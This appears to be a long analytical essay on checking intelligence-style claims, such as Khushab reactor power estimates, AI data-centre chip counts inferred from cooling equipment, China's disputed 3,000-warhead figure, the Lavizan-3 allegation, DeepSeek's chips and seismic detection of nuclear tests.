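| Dhruva | 100 MWt | 3.7 m | about 6 m, water-filled vault |
| Savannah River (P, K and L) | 300 to over 2,000 MWt | 5 m | not given |
| Khushab II | disputed | disputed | 5 m, if the ring is a shield |

The iron rings at CIRUS match the object at Khushab within the image's margin of error. Because Dhruva's vault was wider than the Khushab ring, Cochran inferred that the new reactor would be less powerful than Dhruva.

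He also checked the claim about the order of construction. At NRX and CIRUS, workers had to install a supporting floor, wider than the vessel, before the vessel itself. Dhruva's vessel came from a workshop that could machine it precisely, and a crane must have lowered it into the finished vault. Even the vessel of a 2,084 MWt Canadian power reactor was shipped to its site in China in one piece. None of these reactors had a vessel assembled on site before the vault was built. The Institute's observation that workers had welded the rings together inside the building therefore fits a shield better than a vessel.

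Some of Cochran's other arguments are weaker. He thought the ring looked too thick and dark for a thin steel or aluminium vessel, but the shielding he had in mind is only about 0.3 metres thick, less than half a pixel in the image. He also noted that the building's footprint, about 4,550 square metres, was closer to Dhruva's than to a Savannah River reactor's. But he agreed with the Institute that a building's size is a poor guide to the reactor's power. The room that houses a Savannah River reactor appears smaller than Dhruva's, although the American reactors eventually ran at more than twenty times the power.

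### The cooling calculation

Khushab I sheds its heat through a row of cooling cells in which fans draw air past warm water. Cochran measured the row at about 58 metres by 10 metres, with eight cells. A Russian estimate from the late 1950s gave cells of this kind a maximum of 0.093 to 0.116 MWt per square metre of tower. Multiplying the two gives the heat the row can remove:

580 m² × 0.093 to 0.116 MWt per m² = 54 to 67 MWt

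Cochran thought this fit a reactor of about 40 MWt, since the Russian figures may overstate how much heat the cells can remove in summers as hot as Khushab's. By the same calculation, a 1,000 MWt reactor would need between 8,600 and 10,800 square metres of such cells, or 15 to 19 rows like the existing one. He thought Pakistan would more likely have to use another technology, such as a pair of round towers 30 metres across. When the US Department of Energy wanted to restart a Savannah River reactor in the 1980s, one option was to dig a 1,000-acre cooling lake. Any of these would be easy to see in satellite images.

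Pakistan had not yet built the new reactor's cooling system, so Cochran said in advance what would settle the matter. Cooling cells of about 70 square metres each, numbering 8 to 16, would be strong evidence of a reactor between 50 and 100 MWt. He expected an answer in a year or two. The argument about the ring could have gone on indefinitely, because a roof now hid it and no outsider could look inside, but the cooling cells would stand in the open where both sides could count them.

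Cochran's own estimate was 40 to 100 MWt. Using the Institute's arithmetic, a reactor of that size would produce 8 to 20 kg of plutonium a year instead of more than 200 kg, enough for two to five weapons instead of 40 to 50. Cochran still expected the reactor to at least double Pakistan's plutonium production. He added that Pakistan might need only 2 to 3 kg per weapon if it surrounded the plutonium with highly enriched uranium, which would raise the top of the range to ten weapons a year.

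### What Pakistan built

In *Update on the Construction of the New, Large Khushab Reactor*, published on 4 October 2006, the Institute's Albright and Brannan still believed that the reactor could run at far higher power than Cochran thought. They said the issue was unsettled and asked both governments to publish any evidence for their claims.

By September 2008 a row of cooling towers was visible. The Institute now expected the second reactor and a similar third one to run at "about 100 megawatts or more", according to *Pakistan-India nuclear arms race feared* (2008), a Reuters story in Dawn. The estimate had fallen by a factor of ten in two years. Albright and Brannan's brief the following spring, *Update on Khushab Plutonium Production Reactor Construction Projects in Pakistan* (2009), gave no figure for power but still labelled the cylinder inside the third reactor a reactor vessel.

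Mian, Nayyar and Rajaraman (2009), in *Exploring Uranium Resource Constraints on Fissile Material Production in Pakistan*, examined the completed cooling system. They found eight towers identical to those at Khushab I, plus a few of a different design that added at most 20 per cent to the area and might have had another purpose. This was the low end of what Cochran had described, and his coefficients give such a system a capacity of about 54 to 81 MWt.

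Mian and colleagues also checked the estimate without relying on the reactor's appearance. Pakistan mined about 40 tonnes of uranium a year and could not import any for weapons. That would fuel only about 150 MWt of reactors at Khushab. At the same rate of fuel use, a single reactor running at 1,000 MWt for 220 days a year would need about 220 tonnes, more than five times the country's annual output.

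The Institute's original report contained a similar warning. Albright and Brannan had calculated that a reactor of the size they estimated might need 100 to 150 tonnes of heavy water. The plant at Khushab made about 13 tonnes a year, so filling the reactor would have taken roughly eight to twelve years of production. They offered this as a possible reason for the slow construction, but it was equally a reason to doubt their size estimate.

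Tamara Patton, who had modelled the Syrian factory in 2011, did the most careful work on the cooling system. In *Combining Satellite Imagery and 3D Drawing Tools for Nonproliferation Analysis*, Patton (2012) built 3D models of the reactors and used the horizontal area of the cooling towers to estimate how much heat the towers could remove. The method gave 40 to 90 MWt for each of the three completed reactors. These are upper limits because, as she explained in Arms Control Wonk's *Patton on Pakistan's U Supply* (2012), the reactors could be somewhat smaller than their cooling systems allow, or Pakistan could run them below capacity.

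The Institute for Science and International Security eventually used the cooling towers too, as it had for the first reactor. Its *Analysis of IKONOS Imagery of the Plutonium Production Reactor at Khushab, Pakistan* (2000) put the capacity of that reactor's towers at 50 to 100 MW. *Pakistan's Inventory of Weapon-Grade Uranium and Weapon-Grade Plutonium Dedicated to Nuclear Weapons* (Albright, 2015) estimated 80 to 120 MWt each for the second and third reactors.

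The table applies the Institute's 2006 calculation to each estimate, assuming 0.2 kg of plutonium a year for each MWt and 4 to 5 kg per weapon. Patton's figure is her upper limit for Khushab II, converted from average power over the year to full power.

| Source | Main basis | Power of Khushab II | Plutonium a year | Weapons a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Institute, July 2006 | Ring taken for the vessel | over 1,000 MWt | over 200 kg | 40 to 50 or more |
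| Cochran, September 2006 | Ring taken for a shield | 40 to 100 MWt | 8 to 20 kg | 2 to 5 |
| The Institute, September 2008 | Not stated by Reuters | about 100 MWt or more | 20 kg or more | 4 to 5 or more |
| Mian and colleagues, 2009 | Cooling towers and uranium supply | about 50 MWt | 10 kg | 2 |
| Patton, 2012 | Area of the cooling towers | up to 66 MWt | up to 13 kg | up to 3 |
| The Institute, 2015 | Cooling towers | 80 to 120 MWt | 16 to 24 kg | 3 to 6 |

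The estimates still differ by a factor of two, and Pakistan has never published the true figure. The Institute thinks the new reactors are about twice as powerful as the first one. The analyst Mansoor Ahmed objected in Defense News' *Fourth Pakistani Reactor Meets Long Term Goal* (2015) that it was speculative to infer higher power from extra cooling towers. His objection is reasonable, because engineers may add spare cooling for hot weather or maintenance. But spare cooling would make the true power lower than the estimates, so it cannot support the figure of 1,000 MWt.

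Albright wrote in 2015 that the power was "not as great as originally predicted". He described the original estimate as a judgement of what the reactor could ultimately do, not of how Pakistan would run it in its early years. The 2006 report did use the word "capable", but it also converted that capability into a number of weapons per year. Albright revised the estimate rather than retracting it, since his 2015 paper still refers to the ring as the reactor vessel. Khushab II was not a false alarm either, because the reactor is real and probably started in 2009. The 2015 paper estimates that Pakistan made about 205 kg of plutonium for weapons in all its reactors from 1998 to the end of 2014, which is as much as the Institute had once expected from Khushab II every year.

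Counting cooling cells works only if the analyst knows what they cool. New buildings at Khushab later raised concern about another reactor. In *Khushab Update*, Burkhard, Lach and Pabian (2017) found the probable base of a cooling tower with room for about 22 fans, more than twice as many as at Khushab I. They also found a slanting conveyor of the kind that carries coal to boilers, and concluded that the site was probably a coal-fired power station. An analyst who assumed the tower served a reactor would have got a plausible thermal power from Cochran's formula.

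### From cooling units to AI chips

For AI data centres, Epoch AI makes cooling equipment one of its main measures of size. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its analysts identify the type of cooling unit in a satellite image, then count the units and their fans. They feed the results, with the size of the fans and the units, into a statistical model based on manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of products. The model estimates how much heat each unit can remove, and from that Epoch AI works out the power of the computing equipment:

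Computing power in MW = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead is slightly more than 1, because lights and power supplies produce heat as well. To get the power of the whole site, Epoch AI normally multiplies by 1.2 for large operators such as Google and Amazon, and by 1.4 for others. It then estimates the number of chips:

Number of chips = computing power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for the rest of the server and network)

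If nobody has disclosed which chips a site uses, Epoch AI infers the type from who owns the site and which chips the owner was acquiring about three months before it opened. It then multiplies the number of chips by the peak speed of each and divides by the speed of an H100 to get the site's capacity in H100-equivalents.

Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, provides a check on the cooling model. One building there has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model estimates their combined capacity at 210.5 MW. The water flow listed in a permit for the towers converts to almost exactly the same figure.

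Suppose the cooling overhead is 1.05, so that the computing equipment draws 200 MW. If each chip uses 1,000 watts and other equipment brings the total to 1.74 times that, the building holds about 115,000 chips. That is 115,000 H100-equivalents if each chip is as fast as an H100, or 230,000 if each is twice as fast, and the satellite image would be the same in both cases.

Epoch AI warns that the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice its model's estimate. Where it had another figure for comparison, the model's estimates were closer, at between 77 and 118 per cent of that figure. Epoch AI also expects 80 per cent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. But the model's errors were larger at first, and Epoch AI adjusted it using some of the same comparisons, so they are not a fully independent test.

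The coefficient also affects estimates for Khushab. Epoch AI estimates that each fan at Omaha removes about 15 MW. Scaled down to the 5-metre towers of Khushab II, that rate would give the eight main towers a capacity of about 100 MW, while Cochran's Russian figures give 54 to 67 MWt. The comparison is rough because the two sites use different equipment in different climates, but it suggests why careful analysts can differ by nearly a factor of two about the same towers.

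Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI got a figure of 1.5 GW for Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin when it applied its model for evaporative cooling towers. The units turned out to be air-cooled condensers, which remove much less heat for their size. As with the Khushab ring, the analysts measured a real object but applied the formula for a different one. At about 1 kW per H100-equivalent, 1.5 GW would have implied some 1.5 million H100-equivalents in the building. Epoch AI noticed that 1.5 GW was unrealistic for a building of that size, and it now describes the error in its published method.

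The cooling model does not cover Amazon's standard data centres, which can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips without any obvious fans outside.

### Colossus and Horinger

xAI's Colossus in Memphis shows how precise the method is at a well-documented site. As the Federation of American Scientists reports, Epoch AI's calculations gave a range of about 200 to 500 MW, and the published capacity was 300 MW. The range contains the right answer, but its top is two and a half times its bottom. The published figure was also available to everyone involved, so this was not a blind test.

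The substations gave a tighter estimate. Memphis's utility had said that one planned substation would supply 150 MW. The Federation's analyst saw another of about the same size and inferred that it could supply the same amount. The utility's announcements supported this inference: xAI was already receiving 150 MW (142 MW through the planned substation and 8 MW through an older one) and had asked for another 150 MW. Like Pakistan's uranium supply, a grid connection limits what a site can do regardless of how its buildings look. A site can exceed that limit by generating its own power, however, and xAI also had gas turbines on site. An aerial photograph from spring 2025 showed 35 of them, when xAI had been offered permits for 15.

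Epoch AI tries to collect several such figures for each site. For OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, it had six estimates, ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building, from sources that included reports of the power supply and calculations based on cooling equipment and chips. It settled on 147 MW. Agreement among six sources is reassuring only if they are independent. A press report and a company statement may both repeat the same planned figure, and two models may share an assumption about overheads.

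In the United States, Epoch AI often relies on air-quality permits that list a data centre's backup generators, but fewer documents may be available in other countries. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI published a report by Ben Cottier on Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, China. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the site uses Huawei's own Ascend chips and has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

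That percentage is a ratio of two uncertain estimates. If each power estimate had an 80 per cent chance of being within a factor of 1.4, and their errors were independent, the 80 per cent range for the ratio would be about 4 to 11 per cent. Horinger would be far smaller than Colossus 2 anywhere in that range. Uncertainty about the chips would widen the range further, and an analyst who knew only the power and assumed Nvidia chips could get quite a different amount of computing.

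### How an early mistake carries through

After identifying the vessel at Khushab, analysts calculated each later estimate by multiplying the previous one, so a tenfold error in the reactor's power became a tenfold error in the amount of plutonium and the number of weapons. Checking the later arithmetic would not have exposed the error, but comparing the result with the supply of uranium or heavy water could have.

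An accusation about a hidden training run would require more steps than the Khushab estimate. After estimating the number of chips, the accuser would have to assume how many were used, how efficiently they ran and for how long. Three overestimates of 50 per cent each would inflate the result by a factor of 3.4.

The range for Colossus, 200 to 500 MW, is wide enough that it could matter under a treaty. With 200,000 chips and 300 MW, the site uses 1.5 kW per chip. At that rate, the range corresponds to between 133,000 and 333,000 chips. If each chip is equivalent to an H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak speed, the site would need about seven months to reach 10^27 FLOP at the low end and three months at the high end. Two of the proposed agreements would ban training runs above that threshold. An inspector who knew that a run had lasted five months could not tell from the cooling equipment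 alone whether the run had broken the ban.

While a site is still under construction, an accuser can reduce the risk by doing what Cochran did. Someone who alleges that a half-built hall will draw 200 MW can predict that about seven cooling towers like those at Omaha, or chillers with the same capacity, should appear beside it. If the hall opens with only one tower and no other means of cooling, the estimate was wrong.

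## Checking where a claim came from

A wrong figure can also spread from one author to the next. Once several people have published it, each of them seems to have confirmed it. An analyst can check by tracing the figure to whoever stated it first and counting only independent sources. It also helps to ask who gains from the claim and to look for a physical limit on the number. In 2011 a Georgetown University study suggested that China might have 3,000 nuclear warheads, about ten times the usual estimate. Two critics traced its main figure back through blogs and a Hong Kong magazine to a 1986 article by an American.

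### Three thousand warheads

Phillip Karber, a former Pentagon strategist who taught at Georgetown, was advising a Pentagon agency when an earthquake struck Sichuan province in 2008. Chinese news reports described thousands of radiation technicians rushing to the area, and the chairman of Karber's committee asked him to find out why. Karber gave the problem to his students, who concluded that no nuclear weapon had gone off but kept coming across Chinese films of missile troops working in tunnels.

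The project lasted three years and grew to about two dozen students. *Georgetown Students Expose China's Nuclear Weapons Secrets* (2011), The Fiscal Times' version of a Washington Post article, describes how the students scanned Chinese books, ran the text through translation software and built a searchable database of 1.4 million words. They obtained a 400-page manual from the Second Artillery, the force that then operated China's land-based missiles. They also watched two television dramas about Second Artillery soldiers, which matched the manual surprisingly well. In December 2009 a Chinese military newspaper disclosed a tunnel network more than 3,000 miles (about 5,000 km) long (Hsiao, *China's "Underground Great Wall" and Nuclear Deterrence*, 2009).

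To estimate warheads from tunnels, Karber (2011) compared public estimates of 300 to 400 warheads with a figure of 2,350 that he attributed to Chinese data from 1995. Tunnelling had doubled since then, and he argued that if the missile force had grown with it, the public estimates could be too low by a factor of ten. His slides presented the study as a source of hypotheses to test, but a *Wall Street Journal* column in October 2011 and the Post's article in November spread the figure of 3,000 with less caution. By then the study had prompted a congressional hearing and reached the vice chief of staff of the US Air Force, although Karber had not yet formally released it.

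### Where 2,350 came from

Gregory Kulacki, a China analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, looked up the sources that Karber's slide called "Chinese statements". He reported in *Nuclear Quacks and Clucks* (Kulacki, 2011) that they were personal blog posts by people who had seen the number online and wondered whether it was true. A Chinese student living abroad had written the most detailed one in 2007.

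Jeffrey Lewis recognised the estimate of 2,000 Chinese warheads. In Arms Control Wonk's *China's Nuclear Stockpile, Revisited* (2009), he had complained that it was still circulating more than four years after he thought he had debunked it. The estimate came from an essay under the name of Yang Zheng, a university student in Singapore. Arms Control Wonk's *Collected Thoughts on Phil Karber* (2011) traces that essay to Usenet, an early system of internet discussion boards, where an anonymous poster had signed himself "Ma Tuowen" (Mark Twain). The poster had made up a list of Chinese plants producing bomb material. He had not read the magazine article under discussion, only a mathematics professor's summary of it in the same thread.

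The magazine was *The Trend*, published in Hong Kong by opponents of the Chinese Communist Party. Kulacki flew there and searched the back issues until he found the article, which he posted online in *The September 1995 Trend Magazine Article*. It does give the figure of 2,350, but it also describes secret 15-kiloton nuclear tests that nobody had detected, which makes it less credible.

The last link came from one of the blogs on Karber's own slide, which quoted a 1986 article by Bradley Hahn, a US naval officer, in the British journal *Navy International*. Kulacki found a copy at the California Institute of Technology, and *The Sources of Karber's Sources* (Kulacki 2011) compares the texts. Hahn had divided China's arsenal into 44 per cent bombs, 34 per cent strategic missiles, 20 per cent tactical missiles and 2 per cent mines. *The Trend* gave 40, 34, 25 and 1 per cent for the same categories.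 Hahn's total was about 1,230 warheads. In 1995, two weeks before *The Trend*'s article, a sister magazine had published a count that ended in 1985 at 1,245 warheads.

*The Trend* seems to have updated Hahn's total. Adding 124 warheads a year for nine years to 1,230 gives almost exactly 2,350, and the magazine put annual production at 110 to 120 in one period and 140 to 150 in another. Kulacki writes that the magazine claimed to have a leaked Chinese document, while Lewis thinks the mathematics professor introduced that idea by mistake. In either case, the resemblance to Hahn's article makes a leak an unlikely source.

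| Date | Where the figure appeared | Where the author got it |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Hahn's article (about 1,230) | Partly from Chinese contacts |
| September 1995 | *The Trend* (2,350) | Apparently from Hahn, brought up to date |
| Mid-1990s | Usenet discussion | A professor's summary of *The Trend* |
| By 2004 | Essay under Yang Zheng's name | Copied from Usenet |
| 2007 onwards | Chinese blogs | *The Trend* and the essay |
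| September 2011 | Karber's slide | The blogs |
| October and November 2011 | American newspapers (3,000) | Karber |

Seven rows of the table contain the same estimate. Hahn had spent time in China in the 1980s, and Lewis suspects that some of his contacts there were joking with him. An American officer's guess had come back to Washington 25 years later as a Chinese statement.

Karber changed his slides after the criticism. According to *Prof. Karber Adjusts His Report on China's Nuclear Arsenal* (Kulacki, 2011), the new version replaced the total of 2,350 with annual production figures and dropped one reference, the blog that quoted Hahn. One of the new figures, 200 warheads a year, appeared in none of the listed sources. A further version brought back 2,350 as "PRC '95 data". *More on the Chinese Warhead Issue* (Kulacki, 2011) reports that the blog post now cited for that figure named *The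 Trend* in its first sentence. Karber made these revisions without retracting the suggestion that the arsenal could be that large.

### The plutonium limit

Tracing the number showed that Karber had no good evidence for it, but a badly sourced number can still be right. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists therefore asked whether China had enough material for 3,000 warheads. *No, China Does Not Have 3,000 Nuclear Weapons* (Kristensen, 2011) estimates that 3,000 modern thermonuclear warheads would need 9 to 12 tonnes of plutonium (3 to 4 kg each) and 45 to 75 tonnes of highly enriched uranium. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, put China's remaining stock at about 1.8 tonnes of plutonium and 16 tonnes of highly enriched uranium.

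1,800 kg ÷ 3 to 4 kg per warhead = 450 to 600 warheads

That was a ceiling, because countries keep some material in reserve. Kristensen estimated the actual arsenal at about 240 warheads. Lewis did a similar calculation from leaked US Energy Department estimates of 1.7 to 2.8 tonnes, assuming 4 to 8 kg per warhead. He found that this was probably enough for no more than 375 warheads, and for 700 at most.

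The result does not depend much on the choice of estimate. Lewis gives 5 tonnes of plutonium as the top of the range in open sources. Even with that much, China could have made only about 1,700 warheads, assuming only 3 kg in each. To build 3,000 from 1.8 tonnes, it would have needed to use just 0.6 kg per warhead.

Kristensen also found that the study had counted missiles that carry only conventional warheads. It had identified a valley near Kunming as a base for the DF-31, a long-range missile, apparently based on a post in an internet forum. He laid an image of the missile's launcher over the satellite picture and found the roads and tunnel entrances too narrow for it. The site looked more like a munitions depot.

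### Karber's defence, and the arsenal since

Karber was more cautious than the headlines. "I don't have the slightest idea how many nuclear weapons China really has," he told the Post, and he thought nobody else in arms control knew either. In Talk of the Nation's *Team Ignites Debate Over China's Nuclear Tunnels* (2011), a radio interview, he said that Chinese military writers recommended about a mile between missiles in a tunnel. With 3,000 miles of tunnel, that spacing might mean more missiles than outsiders believed. He also said that the 2,350 figure appeared in Baidu's online encyclopedia, China's counterpart to Wikipedia, and that the Russian general staff had published an estimate of 2,000 in 1995.

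The encyclopedia entry probably repeated the earlier claim. The Russian figure could be independent, but Karber did not say how the Russians got it. The spacing of missiles shows how many the tunnels could hold, but they may hold far fewer. Acton (2011), in *The "Underground Great Wall"*, recalls that in 1979 President Carter approved a plan to move 200 American missiles among 4,600 silos so that the Soviet Union would not know which to attack. At that ratio of 23 silos per missile, tunnels with room for 3,000 missiles would shelter about 130. Kulacki thought tunnels might even let China manage with fewer warheads, since more of them would survive an attack.

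Karber's better argument was about the plutonium. The estimates assumed that China had stopped making it for weapons by 1991 and had not diverted any from civilian reactors. Outsiders had also missed a reactor complex under a mountain for 25 years. But by Karber's account, China had never used that reactor, so it had added nothing to the stock. An arsenal of 3,000 warheads would require at least 7 tonnes more plutonium than the panel's estimate. China's two known military reactors had made about 2 tonnes in total, so another 7 tonnes would take the lifetime output of about seven more reactors like those.

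The study was right that China had built a very large tunnel system for its missiles, and the students had collected more public material on it than anyone else. The Pentagon's 2011 report to Congress highlighted the new tunnels for the first time, and some officials credited Karber's work, but they did not accept his number. A senior defence official said there was "no change in our assessment", according to AFP's *US experts skeptical over report on China nuclear force* (2011).

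China's arsenal has since grown quickly. The Federation's analysts put it at about 410 warheads in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2023* (Kristensen, Korda and Reynolds, 2023), about 600 in *Chinese nuclear weapons 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), and about 620, the current estimate, in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). This growth does not vindicate Karber, whose claim was about 2011. The Pentagon put the stockpile in the low 200s as late as 2020, and 620 is only about a fifth of 3,000.

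The panel has also raised its estimate of China's plutonium, to 2.9 tonnes in 2023. China is not thought to have produced much for weapons in the meantime, so most of the increase probably reflects better information about old production. Kristensen's 2011 limit was therefore too low by more than a third. At 3 to 4 kg per warhead, the new figure allows 725 to 970 warheads, still well short of 3,000. Kristensen's limit was rough, but it was enough to rule out the claim of 3,000 because that claim was five times as high.

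The latest figures for China's warheads, "the low 600s" from the Pentagon and 620 from the Federation, also count as less than two independent sources. Kristensen and colleagues explain that they can reproduce the Pentagon's figure from the forces they can see only by assigning up to 160 warheads to new missile silos. Their own estimate includes many warheads for missiles that China is still deploying. They warn that governments and private experts can build on each other's estimates, sometimes without readers knowing.

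### An exile group's word

The alarm about Lavizan-3 came from an organisation that was famous for an earlier success. On 24 February 2015 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, announced that Iran was secretly enriching uranium at a military base in the north-eastern suburbs of Tehran. AFP's *Iran opposition unveils secret Tehran nuclear site* (2015) reports that the group cited "highly placed sources" and showed satellite images from Google Maps. According to The Washington Times (2015), the group said the underground site had operated since 2008 and used two advanced types of centrifuge. Iran was then negotiating limits on its nuclear programme with six world powers, and the group said the site violated those talks. The group wanted to replace the Iranian government, so it stood to gain if the talks failed.

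A company called Matiran officially used the site to produce passports and identity cards. In *Background on False Lavizan-3 Story* (2015), Phil Baxter, a doctoral student at the Georgia Institute of Technology, compared the allegation with satellite images. Digging large underground halls leaves spoil and disturbed ground, and his best evidence was that the ground above the alleged halls had not changed since 2004. Snow also lay evenly over it in winter, though warm air from ventilation might have melted bare patches.

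Some of Baxter's other evidence was weaker. He saw no electrical substation and no tunnel entrance for lorries, but a small research hall might need neither, and he accepted this about the entrance. He also found no motor vehicle in more than a dozen images taken over ten years. But each image records a single moment, and a visitor later turned out to have driven straight in.

The group had also shown a photograph of a heavy door, supposedly lined with lead to stop radiation leaking. Baxter replied that uranium mainly gives off alpha particles, which a few sheets of paper can stop. A blogger then found the same photograph on the website of an Iranian company that sold safes. In *Iran regime's hysteric reaction to NCRI* (2015), the group still insisted that the picture showed one of the doors installed at the site, demanded an immediate IAEA inspection and accused Iran of buying time to destroy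 the evidence. That accusation would have made the claim hard to disprove, because if inspectors had found nothing, the group could have blamed the delay.

Lewis and Paul-Anton Krüger, the reporter who had found the builder of the Syrian textile mill, looked for someone who had been inside the Matiran site. People who contribute to OpenStreetMap, a free public map, sometimes upload GPS records of their journeys. Lewis found four records that showed a European travelling between a Tehran hotel and the site on consecutive days in February 2013. The times showed no long stops at checkpoints, although the group had said the site was in a restricted military zone. The traveller confirmed to Lewis's team that the site made identity cards and regularly received foreign visitors.

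A visitor sees only the rooms the host chooses to show. Lewis wrote on his blog that the site was exactly what Iran said it was, but in a later study he concluded more cautiously that it "probably does not house a secret centrifuge facility". That conclusion, the undisturbed ground and the photograph of the door make Lavizan-3 a probable false alarm. Wikimapia, another map the public can edit, had meanwhile labelled the site as the group described it. Anyone who later found the label could have mistaken it for a second source.

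In August 2002, the group had correctly reported a secret nuclear site at Natanz. IAEA inspectors who visited the following February found that Iran was building an enrichment plant there. Albright (2007), in *Iran's Nuclear Program*, dates the international crisis over Iran from the group's 2002 disclosures. But the group had wrongly described Natanz as a plant for making reactor fuel. The Institute publicly identified it as an enrichment plant in December 2002.

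The group's disclosure of Natanz was a good reason to examine its next claim, but not to believe it unchecked. The disclosure shows that the group once had accurate information about one site. Nobody outside knows who supplied it, or whether the same person was behind the 2015 claim. A fair record should also include every site the group had named. If an organisation names twenty secret sites and two prove real, it has been right one time in ten, however important those two were. Exile groups may well know people whom no outside analyst can reach, as the defector's photographs from Myanmar showed, but they also have a cause to advance.

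### Fifty thousand chips

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled the best American ones, reportedly at a fraction of the cost. On 23 January Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the American data company Scale AI, told CNBC that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100 chips. He said the company could not talk about them because US export controls barred their sale to China. Elon Musk replied "Obviously" online, which spread the claim further but added no evidence.

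The number was at least two months old. In November 2024 Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, had posted on X that DeepSeek had "over 50k Hopper GPUs". Wang did not name a source, so we can't be certain he took the number from Patel. If he did, the two men count as one source.

The H100 is one of several chips in Nvidia's Hopper family. Nvidia designed the H800 for China, with the same computing speed as the H100 but slower connections between chips. After the United States banned the H800 too, Nvidia offered the much slower H20. On 31 January SemiAnalysis published a fuller estimate and warned that 50,000 Hopper chips were not the same as 50,000 H100s. It put DeepSeek's access at about 10,000 H100s and 10,000 H800s, with H20s making up most of the rest. The table compares the chips by peak speed, on the assumption that all of the rest were H20s.

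| Chip | Number | US rules on sales to China | Speed relative to an H100 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 10,000 | Banned | 1 | 10,000 |
| H800 | 10,000 | Legal until October 2023 | 1 | 10,000 |
| H20 | 30,000 | Legal in January 2025 | 0.15 | 4,500 |
| Total | 50,000 | | | 24,500 |

Changing "Hopper" to "H100" therefore doubled the implied computing power. It also implied that all 50,000 chips were smuggled, when DeepSeek could have bought most of them legally. Wang also said that DeepSeek had the chips, whereas SemiAnalysis had estimated how many DeepSeek had access to, and DeepSeek shared those with High-Flyer, the investment fund behind it.

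Many people set the claim against DeepSeek's own figures, as though one of the two had to be false. The company had reported training V3, the model on which it built R1, with 2,048 H800s. That was the number of chips in one training run, and a company can own many more than it uses for a single run. DeepSeek's figure also passes a rough check. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations for each active parameter (the adjustable numbers the model uses at each step) and each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

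6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 operations

DeepSeek reported 2.8 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on 2,048 chips. Each chip would have had to perform about 3.3 × 10^14 operations a second, a third of its peak speed, which is realistic. Outsiders can confirm the model's size by examining the model, but they have only DeepSeek's word for the amount of training text and the chip-hours.

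No physical limit rules out the 50,000 chips in the way that the supply of plutonium ruled out the 3,000 warheads. SemiAnalysis estimated that Nvidia had made more than a million H20s in nine months. Koopmanschap and Barten expect a gap of about a million chips to remain in worldwide records, enough to hide 50,000 H100s twenty times over. A single site with 50,000 H100s would draw about 50 MW and should be visible to satellites, but SemiAnalysis thought DeepSeek's chips were spread over several sites.

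Everyone who spoke had a stake in the claim. Scale AI sold data to DeepSeek's American competitors, and that same week Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement urging President Trump to win the "AI war". DeepSeek had an obvious reason to keep quiet about any banned chips, and Nvidia had a reason to deny that its products were reaching China illegally. Because these motives conflict, they can't show who was right, but they are a reason to give little weight to an unsupported statement from any of the three.

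In June 2025 Reuters quoted an unnamed senior US official who said that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s, and Nvidia replied that the company had used lawfully acquired H800s. In September 2025 DeepSeek's researchers reported in *Nature* that they had used 512 H800s to turn V3 into R1. They also acknowledged owning A100s, an older chip under the same export ban. None of these statements gives the total number of chips the company has. One firm's estimate of 50,000 mixed Hopper chips is plausible, but the claim of 50,000 H100s is unproven and contradicts the firm that probably started it.

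### A company's account of its own building

Analysts should check a company's announcements about its own site, even though nobody knows the building better. In April 2025 Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete at the data centre it is building in Ajman. An image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, but builders might have caught up by the time of the announcement. Later images that the Federation of American Scientists collected rule this out, at least if "steel structures" means the frame of the building. On 28 May and 10 June builders were apparently still laying concrete slabs over the foundations. By 22 August a metal frame covered most of the site, but the eastern end was still bare, so the announcement was at least four months early.

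The opening date was wrong too. In October 2024 Khazna said the 100 MW site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025. This was ambitious, since data centres usually take 18 to 30 months from concept to opening, and in April 2025 the company moved completion of the first phase to December 2026. In mid-November 2025 builders were still working on the roof. Anyone who had relied on the first announcement to accuse the operator of a secret training run there in September 2025 would have been wrong, because the site was still under construction.

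Khazna may have been optimistic, or have timed its news for publicity. Its statement on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground was accurate, as a free satellite image from the day before confirms. A company that wanted to hide a training run would have the opposite incentive, and might announce delays at a hall that was already working. An analyst would then have to look for finished cooling equipment and a live power connection beside the supposedly empty building.

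## Judging what a site is doing from faint signals

An analyst may know what a site is for and still not know what is happening there. By 2010 specialists knew where North Korea tested its bombs, yet scientists still disagree about whether a small one went off there that May. The evidence is traces of radioactive gas and a tremor about 300 times weaker than the one from North Korea's first nuclear test. Two other alarms about secret tests, in Russia in 1997 and Iran in 2024, involved stronger tremors and were easier to settle.

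### How an explosion differs from an earthquake

An underground explosion pushes the rock outward in every direction. This mainly produces P-waves, which squeeze and stretch the rock along their direction of travel. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other along a fault. This produces strong S-waves, which shake the rock from side to side and arrive after the P-waves. Seismologists therefore divide the strength of the P-waves by that of the S-waves, and a high ratio points to an explosion.

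Seismologists trying to tell an explosion from an earthquake can also look at which way the ground first moves. An explosion pushes it away from the source at every station, while an earthquake pushes it away at some stations and pulls it toward the source at others. Depth helps too, because nobody has tested a bomb more than about 3 km down and many earthquakes start far deeper.

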